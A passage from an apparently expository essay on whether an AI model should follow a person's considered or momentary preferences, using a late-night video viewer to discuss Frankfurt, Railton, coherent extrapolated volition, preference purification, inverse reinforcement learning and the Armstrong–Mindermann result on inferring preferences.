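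A considered preference could also require less information. To decide when to go to bed, the viewer only needs to know how she will feel in the morning and what she would miss by logging off, not how every life she might lead compares. An advisor who knew only these things would still be recognisably her and could explain the advice in terms she would understand. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are much stronger for choosing a career or a way of life than for choosing whether to watch another clip.

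### Specifying a procedure

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety, proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had matured together for longer and were closer to the people they wish to be. It would then act on those predicted wishes where they agreed.

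Yudkowsky named some of the ways this could go wrong. "Spread" is the degree to which the prediction depends on chance, as it would if a person's conclusion depended on the order in which she heard two arguments. If the spread is large, the AI should hesitate to act for her. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as she is now. Full-information accounts have the same problem when the advisor becomes a stranger to the person. The proposal can identify these problems but doesn't remove them. The woman who approves of her subordination shows another difficulty, since she may wish to be a more obedient wife. More knowledge might change that wish, but using the wish itself as a guide could strengthen it.

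Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has suggested staying much closer to the actual person. His one-step hypotheticals are short events, such as a question from a friend or an email, that would lead someone to mentally compare two situations. Armstrong writes the judgment she would make, spoken or not, as a number, J(*a*, *b*). If it is positive, she prefers *a* to *b*, and its size is the strength of the preference. Swapping the two reverses the sign, so J(*b*, *a*) = −J(*a*, *b*).

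Real preferences may depend on the circumstances. At breakfast the viewer prefers sleep to a clip, but at eleven she prefers the clip, so *a* and *b* have to specify the time as well as the activity. Even then, a person might leave out another condition that matters to her because she has never noticed that it does.

Nobody could put every possible question to the viewer, so a machine would have to estimate how she would react. Armstrong imagines many versions of the same period, perhaps a week, each beginning with a different event. The event must be brief and come first, so that the machine learns about her values without much chance to change them. Some of the questions should be new to her, such as Armstrong's example of whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. For the willing addict, a useful question might be whether he would take a pill that painlessly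 ended his craving. He may never have considered this, and his first reaction would reveal something his usual praise of the drug does not.

This method handles the two arguments by recording the viewer's response in two versions of the week, one in which she hears the sleep researcher first and one in which she hears the sociologist first. Armstrong expects many such contradictions and thinks their pattern carries information, but someone still has to decide how to combine the answers. A person may also answer a strange question more or less at random, then defend the answer later to seem consistent. Armstrong avoids this by taking only the first reaction, but that reaction can still be arbitrary. It will also usually reflect the person's upbringing. For the woman who approves of her subordination, the short intervention protects her from manipulation but may also preserve what her parents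 taught her.

People know roughly when to distrust a stated preference, for instance in a courtroom or a political argument, and when to distrust a choice. But a designer has to use judgment to write these exceptions into a procedure, and anyone who checks the exceptions has to use judgment too, so a version of the regress returns. Armstrong concludes that designers need a theory of what human values are, because without one they have no principled way to say when a procedure has failed.

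### Recording values apart from preferences

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, also want a theory of this kind, though one that leaves open which values people should hold. They object to representing what people want as a ranking of outcomes. A ranking shows that someone prefers *a* to *b*, but not whether she does so from conviction, addiction or social pressure. Correcting the ranking for mistakes, or excluding choices made under bad conditions, requires judgments that the ranking doesn't contain, such as what counts as full information. They think writing values down as plain text doesn't solve the problem either. An instruction to "be helpful" doesn't determine whether an AI should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

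One proposal, thick models of value, builds in some assumptions about what a value is. A designer might accept only things that people regard as part of living well, which would exclude wealth if someone wants it only as a means. The designer might instead require that a value come from situations in which people faced a real moral choice, or that it hold up across different people and contexts. A designer could also require any new value to improve on an old one, for example by correcting an omission or resolving a conflict. If honesty and tact conflict, respect for the listener may explain when each should come first.

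Edelman and colleagues' main example is a method that Klingefjord and colleagues developed, in which a language model interviews people about difficult choices. One choice was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. The model asks participants what they would pay attention to when choosing their words to her, such as whether they are being kind or supportive. The method treats these criteria as values if people care about them for more than their usefulness. A survey, by contrast, might collect the labels "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

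For the viewer, a record of this kind might list being a good friend and being alert at work as things she values, and treat her urge to watch the next clip as something else. It would also include her reasons, so that an assistant could apply them if her working hours changed. The idea of improvement also helps with the case of the woman who approves of her subordination. Perhaps she values deference because she cares about her family, and could come to see that deference leaves out her own place in that family. She would then be changing her mind for a reason she accepts. But someone has to judge that this change is a correction and that becoming more obedient would not be, and she may disagree.

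Edelman and colleagues say a good model should separate values from things such as addictions, but Frankfurt's willing addict fully endorses his addiction. Excluding his craving just because it is an addiction would overrule him, while accepting whatever he endorses would remove the model's protection against addiction. Asking what he values about the drug may help if he wants relief from loneliness. If he says he values the craving itself, the model needs a further principle. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

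### The late night again

Under all these accounts, the viewer's considered preference on the ordinary night is to sleep. What she wants at eleven doesn't qualify because it depends on a passing pull, and a considered preference has to hold up when the pull is gone. The accounts also start from her own attitudes rather than from a list of what is good for everyone. They identify her two preferences but leave open whether the considered one should prevail over the momentary one.

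The agreement ends if we change her history. Suppose she grew up in a strict household and feels ashamed whenever she watches videos. She wholeheartedly wants never to act on her wish to watch them. Most nights she scrolls alone, but on Thursdays she watches with two old friends who live abroad, and they message each other until midnight. She hasn't realised that without those evenings the friendships would fade and she would be lonely.

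Frankfurt's test implies that she should be asleep by eleven every night, because she disowns the wish to watch. Watson would ask whether she can defend her rule in a cool moment. If she can't, her shame is like the recoil from divorce, and her values may favour Thursdays with her friends. Railton's advisor would foresee both the tiredness and the loneliness, and might want her to keep her Thursdays even if she could defend the rule. She would probably answer Armstrong's questions one way when a friend writes to say that they missed her and another way when a doctor asks how she is sleeping. A thick model might record that she values friendship, and treat Thursdays differently from the nights when she scrolls alone.

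An assistant that followed Frankfurt's test would therefore turn off her phone at eleven on a Thursday, but one that followed Railton's advisor would probably leave it on.

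## Which preferences should govern behaviour?

The choice between Frankfurt's test and Railton's advisor matters only if the viewer's considered preference ought to beat her momentary one at all. Most people assume that it should, at least on an ordinary night. The reasoning behind that assumption runs roughly like this:

1. The viewer's evaluations conflict. At breakfast she ranks sleep above another hour of videos, and at eleven she ranks the videos above sleep.
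2. Her considered evaluation is better informed than her momentary one, or more truly her own.
3. When two of her evaluations conflict, whichever is better informed or more truly her own has greater authority over what she does.
4. So her considered preference should govern her behaviour.

An evaluation has authority, in this sense, if a person has reason to act on it even when a competing evaluation is stronger. Critics have disputed all three premises, and some people who accept the conclusion deny that anyone else may enforce it.

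### Whether the evaluations conflict

Someone could deny the conflict by describing the options in more detail. At breakfast, the viewer compares sleep with an hour of videos on some future evening. At eleven at night, she compares sleep with an hour of videos now, after a hard day, with a clip already playing. If these are different options, she can rank them differently without contradicting herself.

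*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. Joe looks inconsistent to a theorist who treats "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as the same thing, but Joe may not see them that way.

If every difference in circumstances created a new option, though, nobody could break a resolution. A better test is whether the person would give the difference as a reason for acting differently. The viewer might say that a hard day is a good reason to watch for an hour, in which case her plan should have allowed for them. She would probably not say the same of the next clip starting by itself. On most nights nothing else has changed, so the first premise holds in her case.

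### What she knows at breakfast and at eleven

The second premise is harder to defend. At eleven the viewer still knows about tomorrow's meeting and what five hours' sleep feels like. The difference is how vividly she can imagine each result. At breakfast, still tired from last night, she feels the harm of a late night and only remembers the fun, while at eleven the reverse is true.

Infante and colleagues describe two experiments in which people's evaluations shifted although they had learned nothing new. In one, by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. The median valuation of the mug was $7.12 among students who had already received it and $3.12 among those who hadn't. In the other, by Read and van Leeuwen, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon,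 when most were hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. It seems irrational for the time of day to affect the choice of next week's snack, but as Infante and colleagues point out, we can't conclude from this whether an apple or a Mars bar is the better choice.

A defender can reply that the viewer's breakfast preference isn't automatically her considered one. Reflection has to consider both sets of facts, and she could make that easier by keeping a diary of how much she enjoyed each late night and how she felt the next day. A preference based on thirty such entries would be better informed than one based on tonight's clip. But the improvement would come from the diary, and her calmness at breakfast would add little. If the entries showed that late nights rarely harmed her, her considered preference should change.

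### Huckleberry Finn

Sometimes a feeling contains information that reflection misses. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape slavery by raft. Huck grew up among slave owners and believes he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never harmed him. He decides to turn Jim in and paddles off to do it. When two men hunting runaway slaves ask whether his companion is white or black, he can't go through with it and says "white". Afterwards he despises himself for his weakness.

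Huck has thought about what to do, and he disowns the sympathy that stops him. By Frankfurt's test, his endorsed desire is to betray Jim, yet almost every reader thinks he was right not to. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), Jonathan Bennett treated the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He compared Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who urged SS officers to keep murdering Jews despite any sympathy they felt. Bennett didn't recommend always acting on sympathy, since a mother who gives in to a frightened child at the doctor's may harm the child. He thought people should keep their principles but revise them when they conflict with their sympathies.

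Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), gives Huck more credit. On her reading, Huck has come to see through his time with Jim that Jim is a person like himself, although he never explicitly forms that belief. His reluctance is therefore a response to the fact that makes betrayal wrong. Arpaly also describes Emily, who is convinced that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry but grows restless and unhappy, and leaves on an impulse she considers irrational. Emily's feelings were a response to signs that the programme didn't suit her, which she had overlooked in her considered judgment.

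A defender of considered preferences could say that Huck's principle depends on false beliefs about Jim and wouldn't survive their correction. That is plausible, but it defends the premise only for idealised preferences. Huck's actual reflection led him to the wrong answer, and an assistant can usually consult only a person's actual reflection.

An assistant should therefore treat a broken resolution as evidence about the resolution as well as the person's willpower. If the viewer stays up only on Thursdays with her friends and feels content the next day, she may resemble Emily. If she stays up every night, whatever is on, and feels worse for it, her rule is probably sound.

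### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues also object more generally to the second premise, arguing that there may be no underlying preference for reflection to find. They criticise preference purification, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to infer what the person would have chosen without them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. According to Infante and colleagues, this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons, or why its reasoning should produce consistent preferences.

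They test the idea by imagining SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes, Einstein's intelligence and Gandhi's self-control, and knows every published fact. He knows how much pleasure the cake would give him and what the fruit would do for his health. But suppose nothing in his reasoning settles how much pleasure is worth how much health. Then he has no overall preference, and he makes no error if he takes whatever is at the front of the counter, as Joe does. He could invent a ranking for the sake of consistency, but it would be odd to say that Joe had held it all along. Similarly, giving the viewer's hour of videos 6 units of enjoyment and 10 of tiredness assumed that she has an exchange rate between the two, and perhaps she doesn't.

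Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, thinks we can often tell what matters most to someone without assuming they have an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that health matters more to him than sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe's regret depends on where he is. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but he would have regretted having to eat fruit if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake. Asking him which setting brings out his true self won't help if his answer also varies with the setting. This weakens the claim that a considered preference is more truly the person's own, because someone must first choose the setting in which to ask him.

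Hausman also suggested presenting the options in an unbiased way, but experimenters disagree about what that would involve. For some pairs of options, people choose one when offered both but put a higher price on the other when they value each separately, and neither method is obviously biased.

The objection doesn't apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that a household has made a mistake if it pays more than it needs to for the same electricity, because there is an independent ranking of prices to judge the choice by. Some of the viewer's late nights involve mistakes of that kind, such as thinking that a twenty-minute clip lasts two minutes. An assistant could correct these without a theory of her true self.

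*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification by appealing to structural rationality, which is about whether a person's attitudes fit together and not about the reasoning that produced them. This removes the need for an inner agent. But clashing attitudes can usually be made consistent in more than one way. The statistician Leonard Savage, for example, preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. His own theory of rational choice ruled out holding both preferences. When he redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets, he saw that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either choice, and he concluded that his second preference had been an error. Infante and colleagues do not object to his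 conclusion, but they find no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the inconsistency. He could have given up the first preference instead. Similarly, the viewer could become consistent by going to bed at eleven or by planning to stay up.

### Counting only uncontradicted choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, rank options by people's choices rather than by hidden preferences. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Under weak assumptions, these rankings can't be circular and never contradict the person's choices. An analyst may first exclude choices made while something impaired the person's attention or ability to carry out a decision, leaving only the admissible choices.

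The late-night example shows when this criterion can rank the two options. Suppose again that the viewer's β is 0.5, so she halves the value of everything in the future, and that a late hour brings 10 units of tiredness. At breakfast she chooses the videos if they will give her more than 10 units of enjoyment, but at eleven she chooses them if they will give her more than 5. Below 5 units she chooses sleep at both times, and above 10 she chooses videos at both times, so the criterion ranks the options clearly. Between 5 and 10 units, the range in which her plans reverse, her choices contradict each other and the criterion gives no ranking.

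If her β were 0.9, the gap would run only from 9 to 10 units, so the criterion would settle nearly every case of mild present bias. But the viewer asked for help because her plans reverse. An analyst could reach a verdict by excluding her choice at eleven as impaired. He would then need a reason to trust her choice at breakfast more, so he would be relying on the second premise again.

### The claims of the present self

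Even if the viewer's considered preference is better informed and more truly her own, someone could reject the third premise, that this gives it more authority. They could argue that the viewer in bed at eleven is just as real as the viewer at breakfast, and is the one who has to give up the fun.

This objection could mean that her enjoyment tonight matters as much as her comfort tomorrow. That is reasonable, but it favours sleep, because the hour is then worth 6 − 10 = −4. Her momentary preference prevails only if tonight's enjoyment is given more weight than tomorrow's tiredness.

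The objection could instead mean that her judgment at eleven should count as much as her judgment at breakfast. If so, pointing out that she felt differently at breakfast doesn't settle anything. But a reason to prefer the breakfast judgment is that at breakfast the fun and the tiredness both lie ahead of her, and she gives them the same weight. This reason doesn't depend on her being calm or having a truer self in the mornings.

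It also doesn't extend to the morning after. By then only the tiredness remains, so she may regret a late night that was worth having. If the hour gave her 12 units of enjoyment and 10 of tiredness, she would have approved of it both at breakfast and at eleven the day before, but she might still wake up regretting it.

A harder case for the third premise is a man who goes to bed at ten, saves most of his salary and turns down nearly every invitation because he plans to enjoy himself later. He keeps postponing the enjoyment. He is calm, knows the facts and endorses his self-denial. His only contrary impulse is an occasional wish to stay for another drink, and according to the argument, he should resist it.

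A defender of considered preferences can say that the planner has made a factual mistake. He keeps predicting that he will enjoy himself later, and twenty years of experience suggest that he won't. If he accepted this, he would plan some pleasure now. In Infante and colleagues' version of the cafeteria, Joe values resolution but also thinks people can follow past resolutions too slavishly, so he has to judge each occasion separately. The planner could adopt the same attitude on reflection. But if he doesn't care about enjoyment at all, he has made no mistake about his own preferences, and anyone who still thinks his life is going badly must appeal to a standard other than those preferences.

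### Who may do the steering

Even if the viewer's considered preference should govern her, others may not be entitled to enforce it. Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Thaler and Sunstein argue that some of it is unavoidable. A cafeteria director has to put something at the front of the counter, and if customers take whatever is there, she can't simply give them what they would have chosen anyway. They conclude that she should arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". The designers of a video platform are in a similar position, since they have to decide whether the next clip starts automatically.

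Infante and colleagues point out that this standard works only if customers have a judgment that doesn't depend on the arrangement of the food. Otherwise the director is relying on her own opinion. They compare her with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child enjoys chocolate, so wanting it isn't a mistake, and the parent is openly overruling the child. When the director calls a customer's choice a mistake, she looks more like a helper than a guardian.

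Hausman and his co-author Brynn Welch object to nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear, on grounds of autonomy, which they define as a person's control over her own evaluations and choices. A nudge that exploits a psychological weakness reduces that control, even if it leads to a good result, whereas rational persuasion doesn't. By this standard, an assistant may show the viewer her diary at eleven but shouldn't hide the play button. Infante and colleagues suspect that Hausman and Welch have brought back the inner rational agent, because they seem to assume a self that reasons free of ordinary psychology. The distinction doesn't depend on that assumption, though, because the viewer can examine her diary and disagree with it, whereas she can't object to the button being hidden if she hasn't noticed.

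Most of the worry about paternalism goes away if the viewer installs the assistant and chooses the bedtime herself. But at eleven she still wants her phone back. A reasonable compromise is to let her unlock it after a ten-minute wait. A passing urge may fade in that time, and if she wants to stay up because her meeting has been cancelled, she loses only ten minutes. Sugden thinks economists should treat citizens as the principals and officials as their agents, and that people who know their choices vary with context may still want others to respect those choices. An assistant built on this view would offer the viewer a lock but return her phone whenever she asked, without a wait.

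### The case for reward

The self-denying planner's built-in reward function might provide the standard he lacks. Butlin proposes testing any such standard by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would have to be good for the person living it. He applies the test using a list of goods that philosophers often name, including pleasure, friendship, virtue, knowledge and achievement.

On Butlin's account, reward is the source of people's other values. It might also be a better guide than reflection in the awkward cases. A life rich in reward would include some of the pleasures that the planner keeps postponing. If sympathy and companionship are innately rewarding, judging by reward might also favour Huck's feeling for Jim over the principle his neighbours taught him.

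For the viewer, the videos may bring more total reward over a single evening, but sleep may bring more over her life, because it leaves her fit for friendships and learning. Butlin thinks achievement and knowledge are the goods a high-reward life would be most likely to lack, but research on people's built-in motivation to learn, explore and master things makes him more hopeful even about those.

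He then gives three reasons for pessimism. One concerns where the agent ends and its environment begins. In the standard theory, reward reaches the agent from outside, but an animal has to perceive its food and generate the reward signal in its own brain. Andrew Barto, one of the theory's founders, therefore argues that the learning agent is a homunculus inside the mind, and that much of the brain belongs to its environment. In that case, someone could produce a high-reward life by stimulating the brain directly.

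de Font Reaulx argues that we should stop identifying the reward signal with the target. On this view, the signal informs a person about what has basic value for them, rather as a fuel gauge informs a driver, and pushing the needle to "full" doesn't fill the tank. This takes care of brain stimulation. But de Font Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation, and illustrates it with Kurt, whose pursuit of holiness we could fully explain even if nothing in the world were holy. A target defined in this way could still fail Butlin's test, because what drives a person needn't be good for them.

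Butlin's second reason is that nobody is sure how pleasure and reward are related. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Many philosophers judge that such a life would not be good. If reward consists of pleasure, a pleasant life in the machine would be highly rewarding, so reward would fail the test. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or only one of several kinds of reward.

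People's reluctance to enter the machine may partly reflect attachment to the lives they already have, so the example doesn't prove that pleasure is all right only when it comes from real things. Butlin uses it to warn about targets that give high scores to simulated lives. The viewer's app raises a milder version of this worry, since clips of strangers chatting may partly satisfy her wish for company without giving her any company.

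The third reason is that she may have several reward functions, or none. If she has several, a designer has to decide how to weight them, which brings back the conflict that reward was meant to settle.

### Giving up preferences as the target

Designers of AI systems have more than two options. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel compared six targets, which Carroll and colleagues list as instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interest or well-being, and values. At eleven, the viewer's instruction might be "play the next one", though she intended only to take a short break. Her behaviour reveals a preference for more videos, and her informed preference is probably for sleep. Her interest is whatever is good for her, even if she disagrees. A target based on values would also cover what she owes the colleagues who depend on her tomorrow.

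Designers may choose among these kinds of preference without noticing. Carroll and colleagues point out that inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour treats revealed preferences as the target, whereas trying to remove cognitive biases could count as trying to recover informed preferences.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects both considered and momentary preferences as the basis for an AI's behaviour. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and differ between contexts. Someone may also have no common scale for comparing two values, as may be true of the viewer's friendships and her sleep. A system that matches her preferences therefore has no stable target. The paper proposes that an AI should follow the norms appropriate to its social role, and that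 everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

A good assistant would presumably remind the viewer about her meeting, keep to limits she has set and be honest with her, as a good secretary would. It would also refuse to help her hurt someone, even if she had thought it over carefully. This is an advantage over following considered preferences, which can be cruel. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad mention sociopaths and sadists when they question whether human preferences are the right target for AI.

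People have to decide what a good assistant does, and they will presumably consult their own considered views. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have therefore moved the question from what the viewer wants tonight to how she and others want assistants to behave. This is an improvement because people can discuss the rules in advance, away from the temptation of the moment. Hard cases remain, since a good assistant respects its user's wishes and the viewer's momentary and considered wishes conflict. Agreement can also be worthless if it leaves out the people it affects, as when Huck's neighbours agreed, without consulting Jim, that Huck should return him to slavery.

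Two works from 2026 develop the critique. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. They chose frequently cited papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four well-known works, mostly on training models from human feedback. The finding therefore describes an influential part of the field where reliance on preferences is likely to be common, and it may not apply to newer research.

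Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, applies the idea of role-specific norms to hospitals. Nurses may emphasise care of the whole patient while physicians emphasise accurate diagnosis, and a system trained on their pooled preferences could lose this difference. By the same reasoning, a sleep clinic and a video platform might need assistants with different norms. Li also argues that asking communities to work out their own norms would place a burden on them and could worsen existing inequalities, because the results would depend on whether each community had the institutions to do it well.

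The table sets each position beside the ordinary late night and the case that gives it the most trouble.

| Position | The viewer at eleven | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| Considered preferences govern | She should sleep, as she planned | Huckleberry Finn, and the planner who never enjoys anything |
| Each momentary judgment counts equally | No verdict, because breakfast and eleven o'clock cancel out | An addict who always wants one more dose |
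| No inner rational agent (Infante and colleagues) | There may be no fact about which she really prefers | Someone who regrets every late night and begs for a lock |
| Only uncontradicted choices count (Bernheim and Rangel) | No ranking, unless an analyst excludes one of her choices | Any true reversal of a plan |
| Reward governs (the target Butlin assesses) | Probably videos over one evening, and perhaps sleep over a lifetime | The experience machine |
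| Role-specific norms govern (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | The assistant reminds her and keeps to the limits she set | Norms that leave out the people they harm, as Huck's neighbours left out Jim |

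## Can considered preferences be learned from choices and statements?

Even if the viewer's considered preference should determine how she spends her evenings, her assistant still has to find out what that preference is. It can watch what she does and listen to what she says, but she opens the app most nights, and her complaints about it vary with how she slept.

### Working backwards from behaviour

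In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead observes a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This requires a planner model, which is an assumption about how the person turns her preferences into behaviour, including the mistakes she makes.

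Let *s* be what a good night's sleep is worth to the viewer the next day. The hour of videos gives her 6 units at the time, as before. We can fix that number because multiplying all her values by the same amount wouldn't change her choices. At eleven the sleep's benefits are in the future, so present bias shrinks them to β*s*. If she watches, the assistant learns only that 6 is greater than β*s*. If β is 1, *s* is below 6 and she is right to watch. If β is 0.5, *s* could be anything below 12, so sleep might be worth nearly twice as much to her as the videos.

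When she arranges in the morning to have the phone locked away, the videos and the sleep both lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally and *s* must be above 6. If she accepts one unit of trouble to have it locked away, β(*s* − 6) is at least 1, so with a β of 0.5, *s* is at least 8. Combined with her choices at night, that puts *s* between 8 and 12. If β is 1, no value of *s* fits both her night and morning choices.

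A machine that assumes β is 1 can still account for her choices by treating some of them as random. Many programs assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip, and slip less often when more is at stake. In the standard formula, the odds that she watches rather than sleeps are *e* raised to the power α(*V* − *S*), where *V* and *S* are the values she puts on the videos and on sleep at that moment. A higher α means fewer slips. Suppose α is 1 and she watches on five nights out of seven. The odds are then 2.5, so at eleven the videos must seem about 0.9 units better than sleep. If β is 1, *s* is about 5.1, but if β is 0.5, *s* is about 10.2. Observing her for another year would make both estimates more precise but no closer together.

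Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she didn't. A program could predict very accurately when she will next smoke and still be wrong about what she values.

### Inferring the bias along with the preference

Their remedy is to have the program infer the bias and the preference together. They return to the walkers who pass a donut shop on the way to a vegetarian café. The program considers many possible walkers, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, what they believe about opening hours, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptation and how often they slip. It works out how likely each of them would be to take the observed route, then applies Bayes' rule:

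P(walker | route) ∝ P(route | walker) × P(walker)

The last term is the program's prior probability for that walker. Each restaurant has one value on arrival and another a moment later, so a donut can be enjoyable at first and regretted afterwards.

When a walker heads for the café but stops at the donut shop, a record of where she ate would show only the donut. From her route, the program infers that either she slips often or she failed to foresee the temptation. If she failed to foresee it, she must prefer the café overall, because otherwise she wouldn't have headed for it. But she can't prefer it by much, or she would have kept walking.

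A single walk often has several possible explanations. A walker who takes the detour to the café may be avoiding temptation, but if a noodle shop on her route was closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

In another test, the walker ate donuts at two lunches out of three and took the detour to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without present bias inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the detour as a mistake. Evans and colleagues then showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the café. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so people may be evenly split. But if people assumed that others prefer whatever they choose most often, nearly all would have said donuts.

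People's explanations also depended on what they already knew. In one experiment, 120 people rated several explanations of a single walk after seeing the walker go to the café twice. They rated temptation highest. When 71 others saw a walk without that history and wrote their own explanations, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary tastes more often than temptation.

Agreement with human judges can't show that the program is right about the walker, because she is fictional and has no preferences to check. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard. Peysakhovich found one by simulating agents whose values he had set. Like his dieter, each agent had a system 1 that liked donuts and a system 2 that preferred a kale smoothie. Agents that started far from the donut walked around it to the smoothie, while those that started close ate the donut.

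A program that assumed the agents were rational inferred that they liked donuts, because nothing else could explain the walks that ended at donuts. An assistant relying on this program would offer a donut to a dieter who would rather have nothing. When Peysakhovich gave the program the correct two-system model, it inferred that only system 1 liked donuts.

Peysakhovich also tried models that were slightly wrong. System 1 might expect to control every later choice, or it might foresee that system 2 will intervene. A program that assumed the first kind of agent, when the agents were of the second kind, made the same mistake as the program that assumed rationality. A program with the opposite error got the order of preferences right. Both programs accounted for temptation and had plenty of data, including the agents' true discount rates, but the first failed because it was wrong about what system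 1 expects. Peysakhovich says nobody yet knows which kind of agent is closer to real people.

### How the same behaviour fits opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine could not avoid these mistakes by making no assumptions about the planner. They suppose that the machine already knows π, the person's behaviour in every possible situation. A planner *p* is any rule that takes a reward function *R* and produces a pattern of behaviour. A planner and a reward function together explain the person if *p*(*R*) = π.

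Any reward function, even one that values only the colour of the viewer's curtains, can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The pair explains everything she does, so her behaviour can't rule out any reward function. Watching her for longer won't help, because the machine already has complete information about her behaviour. Acting on a guess is also risky, because whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

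The curtain theory is silly, and scientists usually deal with silly theories by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write out the planner and the reward function. They argue that this doesn't pick out the right pair:

1. Any pair that explains the viewer contains a full description of her behaviour, since running the planner on the reward function produces π. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π.
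2. A few extra lines of code can turn a description of π into a trivial explanation of it. Trivial pairs are therefore about as short as any pair can be.
3. The pair we would consider correct must also specify which of her choices are mistakes, and how large they are, so it is probably longer.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the correct pair gives another pair that fits equally well and is almost exactly as long.

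For the viewer, who locks her phone away on some mornings and watches on the nights when she has it, the pairs look like this:

| Pair | How she plans | What she values | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | With present bias (β = 0.5) | Sleep at 10 and the videos at 6 | Help her get to bed |
| Greedy | She does whatever is most rewarding at that instant | Turning the key in the morning and watching at night, each for its own sake | Leave everything as it is |
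| Indifferent | She would do the same whatever she valued | Nothing | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
| Reversed | She does what would suit someone with the opposite values | Sleep at −10 and the videos at −6 | Keep her awake |

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the intended pair has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the intended pair is longer, though they offer some evidence. Biases are irregular, and a full account of someone's mistakes would have to include the irregularities. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented gambles like the ones Savage had answered inconsistently,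 people differed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the intended pair turned out to be as short as the trivial ones, the reversed pair would be about as short too. A machine that chose between them by simplicity alone would have no basis for helping the viewer get to bed rather than keeping her awake.

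### Whether modest assumptions are enough

People work out each other's preferences every day. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others value and what counts as sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a machine would need only a few.

Three assumptions that hardly anyone would object to would remove the strange pairs in the table. The first is that the viewer's behaviour depends on what she values, which rules out the indifferent pair. The second is that she values results such as rest and amusement, not the turning of a key, which rules out the greedy pair. The third is that people generally move toward what they value, which rules out the reversed pair.

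But they also allow a less welcome explanation. Suppose sleep is really worth 5 to her and the videos 6. At eleven she judges correctly and watches. In the morning, tired and guilty, she counts the harm of a late night twice, so sleep seems to be worth 10 and she locks the phone away. This explanation predicts the same behavior at night and in the morning as the intended pair, and it is no less plausible psychologically. An assistant that accepted it would try to talk her out of using the lock.

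The assistant could check whether she still pays for the lock on mornings when she is well rested. If she does, guilt is a poor explanation. But this test assumes that a rested person judges better than a tired one. The earlier argument for trusting her at breakfast also assumes that a judgment deserves more trust when both the fun and the tiredness still lie ahead. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the assistant didn't learn either of them from her behaviour.

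So modest assumptions rule out the absurd explanations but do not resolve the ordinary disagreement between the viewer's two judgments. Evans and colleagues resolve it in advance by counting a walker's undiscounted values as her preferences, and Peysakhovich does so by treating system 2's values as the person's own. Their programs can find a considered preference only because the researchers have already decided what counts as one. The viewer could decide this herself by telling her assistant to go by what she wants when she is rested, but the assistant would then be relying on her words as well as her choices.

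### Long sessions and return visits

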